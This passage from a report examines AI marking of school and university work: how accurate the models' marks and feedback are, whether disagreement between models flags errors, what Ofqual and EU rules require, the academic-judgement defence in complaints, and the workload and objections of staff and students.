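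Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) reports that the 1,339 teachers, all in Greece, saw a mark of five out of ten. When that mark was too harsh, their corrected marks were 22% further from the right answer if they thought an AI had given it. When it was too generous, thinking an AI had given it made no difference. The title of Monash University's announcement, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too broad.

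The result is still a warning for universities, because the Durham models marked too harshly when they had no examples. A lecturer who checked those marks might have left many of them too low.

### Practice marks and feedback

Students who ask a chatbot for a practice mark mostly want to know which band their essay would get, so an accurate mark matters more than a correct ranking. If the errors followed a bell curve, about a third of the combined marks at Manchester Metropolitan would have been more than ten marks away from the human mark. The weakest students may be the most likely to be misled, because the models overmarked their work the most, and a student heading for a Third could easily conclude that the essay was finished.

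The order matters when a student compares two drafts, and a higher mark for the second may reflect only more elaborate prose.

A model can give written feedback without giving a mark, but the feedback must still identify real strengths and weaknesses. Yeadon and colleagues cite a study of conceptual physics questions in which about 70% of AI-written comments needed little or no human editing. OpRaise found that human feedback in its sample averaged 100 to 200 words, while the models wrote three to eight times as much. When the lengths were equal, staff and students struggled to tell the models' feedback from human feedback. This shows that the models can imitate the style of human feedback, but not that their advice was right.

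Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, objects that students come to university partly for their instructors' expertise, and miss out on that expertise if an instructor barely engages with AI-drafted feedback. This is an argument for instructors to decide what the feedback should say. OpRaise suggests one way to do this, which is to have a model expand a marker's brief comments.

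### Does disagreement between models reveal their errors?

A university could save time by checking only some machine marks, if it knew which were most likely to be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models could identify those marks. For each piece of work, they compared the spread of the models' marks with the error in the committee's average mark.

Disagreement predicted error very well on the 1,151 school and textbook questions, with a correlation of 0.85. The fifth of answers with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total error. If a human marked those answers, the average error on the rest would be 6.5% of the available marks, compared with 12.7% across all the answers. Sending a human only the 5% with the most disagreement would still remove 19% of the error, if the human marked them correctly.

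| Work | Correlation between disagreement and error |
|---|---|
| School and textbook questions | 0.85 |
| Durham exam questions | 0.40 |
| Scientific plots | 0.13 |
| Essays | −0.28 |

If models disagree on a question with one correct answer, at least one of them must be wrong. Plots have no single correct mark, although human markers agreed well on them. Sending a human the plots that the models disagreed on most was no better than choosing plots at random, because the remaining errors were small differences of degree.

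On essays, the method did worse than random selection. The correlation was −0.28 across 55 scripts, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.51 to −0.02 by this report's calculation, so the true correlation could be close to zero. Yeadon and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a stable human standard, but the models' shared harshness may also have contributed. If the essay test used the models' blind marks, most of the error came from all five models marking too low. They would then agree closely on a script they had all marked far too harshly, and the system would pass it without review.

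Agreement between models is weak evidence that a mark is correct, even for short questions. On 13 of the school and textbook questions, all five models gave full marks to an answer that the humans had given zero. These answers typically had a sensible format and units but the wrong number. On nine others, all five gave zero to an answer with full human marks, sometimes because it was rounded differently from the expected answer. A system that sent answers to a human only when the models disagreed would miss all 22. Giving the models official solutions reduced the first kind of error to two cases but increased the second to 12.

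The three models in the psychology study also shared many of their errors on essays. OpRaise reports that at least two of them chose the same degree band in over 99% of cases. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because at least two of three markers must agree whenever they use only two bands between them.

### Ofqual's rule and the EU AI Act

Ofqual does not permit AI as the sole means of awarding marks, because its regulations require human judgement. Gateway Qualifications explains in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. City & Guilds, another awarding body, tells its assessors to review all submissions in full even when they use AI.

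Ofqual's rule covers GCSEs, A levels and other regulated qualifications in England, but not degrees, which universities award under their own regulations. Ofqual's reasons may still be relevant to degrees. Its head, Bauckham, accepts in *Ofqual boss* (2026) that the volume of marking makes AI appealing. But he told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

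Universities' own policies vary. In *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?*, Daka (2026) found that Imperial College London has strict policies on students' use of AI but apparently no firm guidance on how staff may use it in assessment. Practice there differs between departments.

Yeadon and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act treats systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. The Act allows these systems but imposes duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. An amendment has postponed those duties for such systems until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act is not UK law, though it could affect a British university that teaches in the EU.

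OpRaise also interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, on automated decisions, as giving students a right to an explanation. It advises universities to consider the Equality Act too, since machine marking may affect some groups of students more than others.

### Is a machine mark an academic judgement?

Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator about an unfair marking process, but the Higher Education Act 2004 prevents it from considering matters of academic judgement, such as whether an essay deserved a First.

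Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe that universities could lose this protection by using machine marking. The adjudicator defines academic judgement as a judgement for which an academic expert's opinion is essential. The protection therefore depends on an expert having formed an opinion of the work, and a student can dispute whether anyone did, because that is a question of fact.

In a complaint from July 2025, an MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. The adjudicator gave more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the dissertation than to the result of an AI detection tool. Dickinson points out that this defence would change once AI was officially part of marking.

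Universities usually answer that an academic will check and approve each mark. Dickinson replies that this saves time only if the academic doesn't really rethink the mark, in which case the mark is no longer their judgement. This argument is persuasive when the machine marks first, but much weaker when the academic records a mark before seeing the machine's. Marking in that order, however, saves no marking time.

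Hurried human marking could weaken the same defence, because the university might struggle to show that an expert had considered the work carefully enough. An earlier Wonkhe article describes how academics complained about workload models that allowed 15 minutes to read, grade and comment on a 2,000-word essay.

### Workload and consistency

Copeland, a quality assurance manager at Hult International Business School in London, gives the example of a marker who reads 1,500-word essays from a class of 50 and writes 200 words of feedback on each, processing 85,000 words in total. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that universities are increasingly exploring AI to reduce this workload. OpRaise suggests that academics could spend the time saved on small-group teaching, mentoring or oral exams.

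This report estimates that having Claude Opus 4.5 read those 50 essays would cost about 50 US cents at the price Yeadon and colleagues give. Most of the expense is in checking the marks and testing the system beforehand. A reasonably precise test of ranking needs around 250 essays, which that class would take five years to produce, and the supplier could replace the model several times in that period. Williamson therefore expects AI marking to be more practical where similar tasks and groups of students recur often enough to justify the cost of testing.

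Supporters and opponents both appeal to consistency. Williamson notes that machine marking could remove some of the random error in human marks. Riasat Islam, writing for Queen Mary University of London, objects that identical answers should always get identical marks, which language models can't guarantee. Human markers can't guarantee this either, but people in OpRaise's focus groups tolerated differences between human markers, and sometimes welcomed them, while expecting more of AI.

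### What do staff and students object to?

OpRaise's advisory board, which included academics and students, agreed that humans must have final authority over marks because AI lacks professional accountability. An essay on a University of Manchester staff page warns that educators could become "mere overseers" of systems that determine what counts as good work.

OpRaise also warns that machine marks are least accurate at the boundaries between a First and a 2:1 and between a pass and a fail. Human markers make mistakes there too, but the models' tendency to give middling marks would not average out over a degree, so a student who regularly earns low Firsts could keep getting 2:1s instead.

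Students may also feel they never agreed to machine marking. *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers*, an article in Times Higher Education, reports the University of Leicester's argument that an implicit teaching contract entitles students to assessment by trained human experts. The article calls such commitments hypocritical after decades of disputes over staff pay and conditions.

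Some students in the focus groups said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One from Manchester Metropolitan asked who would be learning if both students and teachers used AI. Staff suspected that universities would use it to cut jobs. The groups had only 11 students and 14 staff, so they are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common each view is. Copeland cites studies from South Africa and South Korea that also found that students distrust AI grading. Dickinson reports that students surveyed about AI marking tend to be vehemently opposed, but adds that the questions rarely specify the type of marking or whether a human is involved.

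Some focus-group participants thought people might have more confidence in a "specialised marking tool" than in "AI marking". But students could not tell from the new name who had decided their marks, and the groups also wanted universities to be open about their use of AI.
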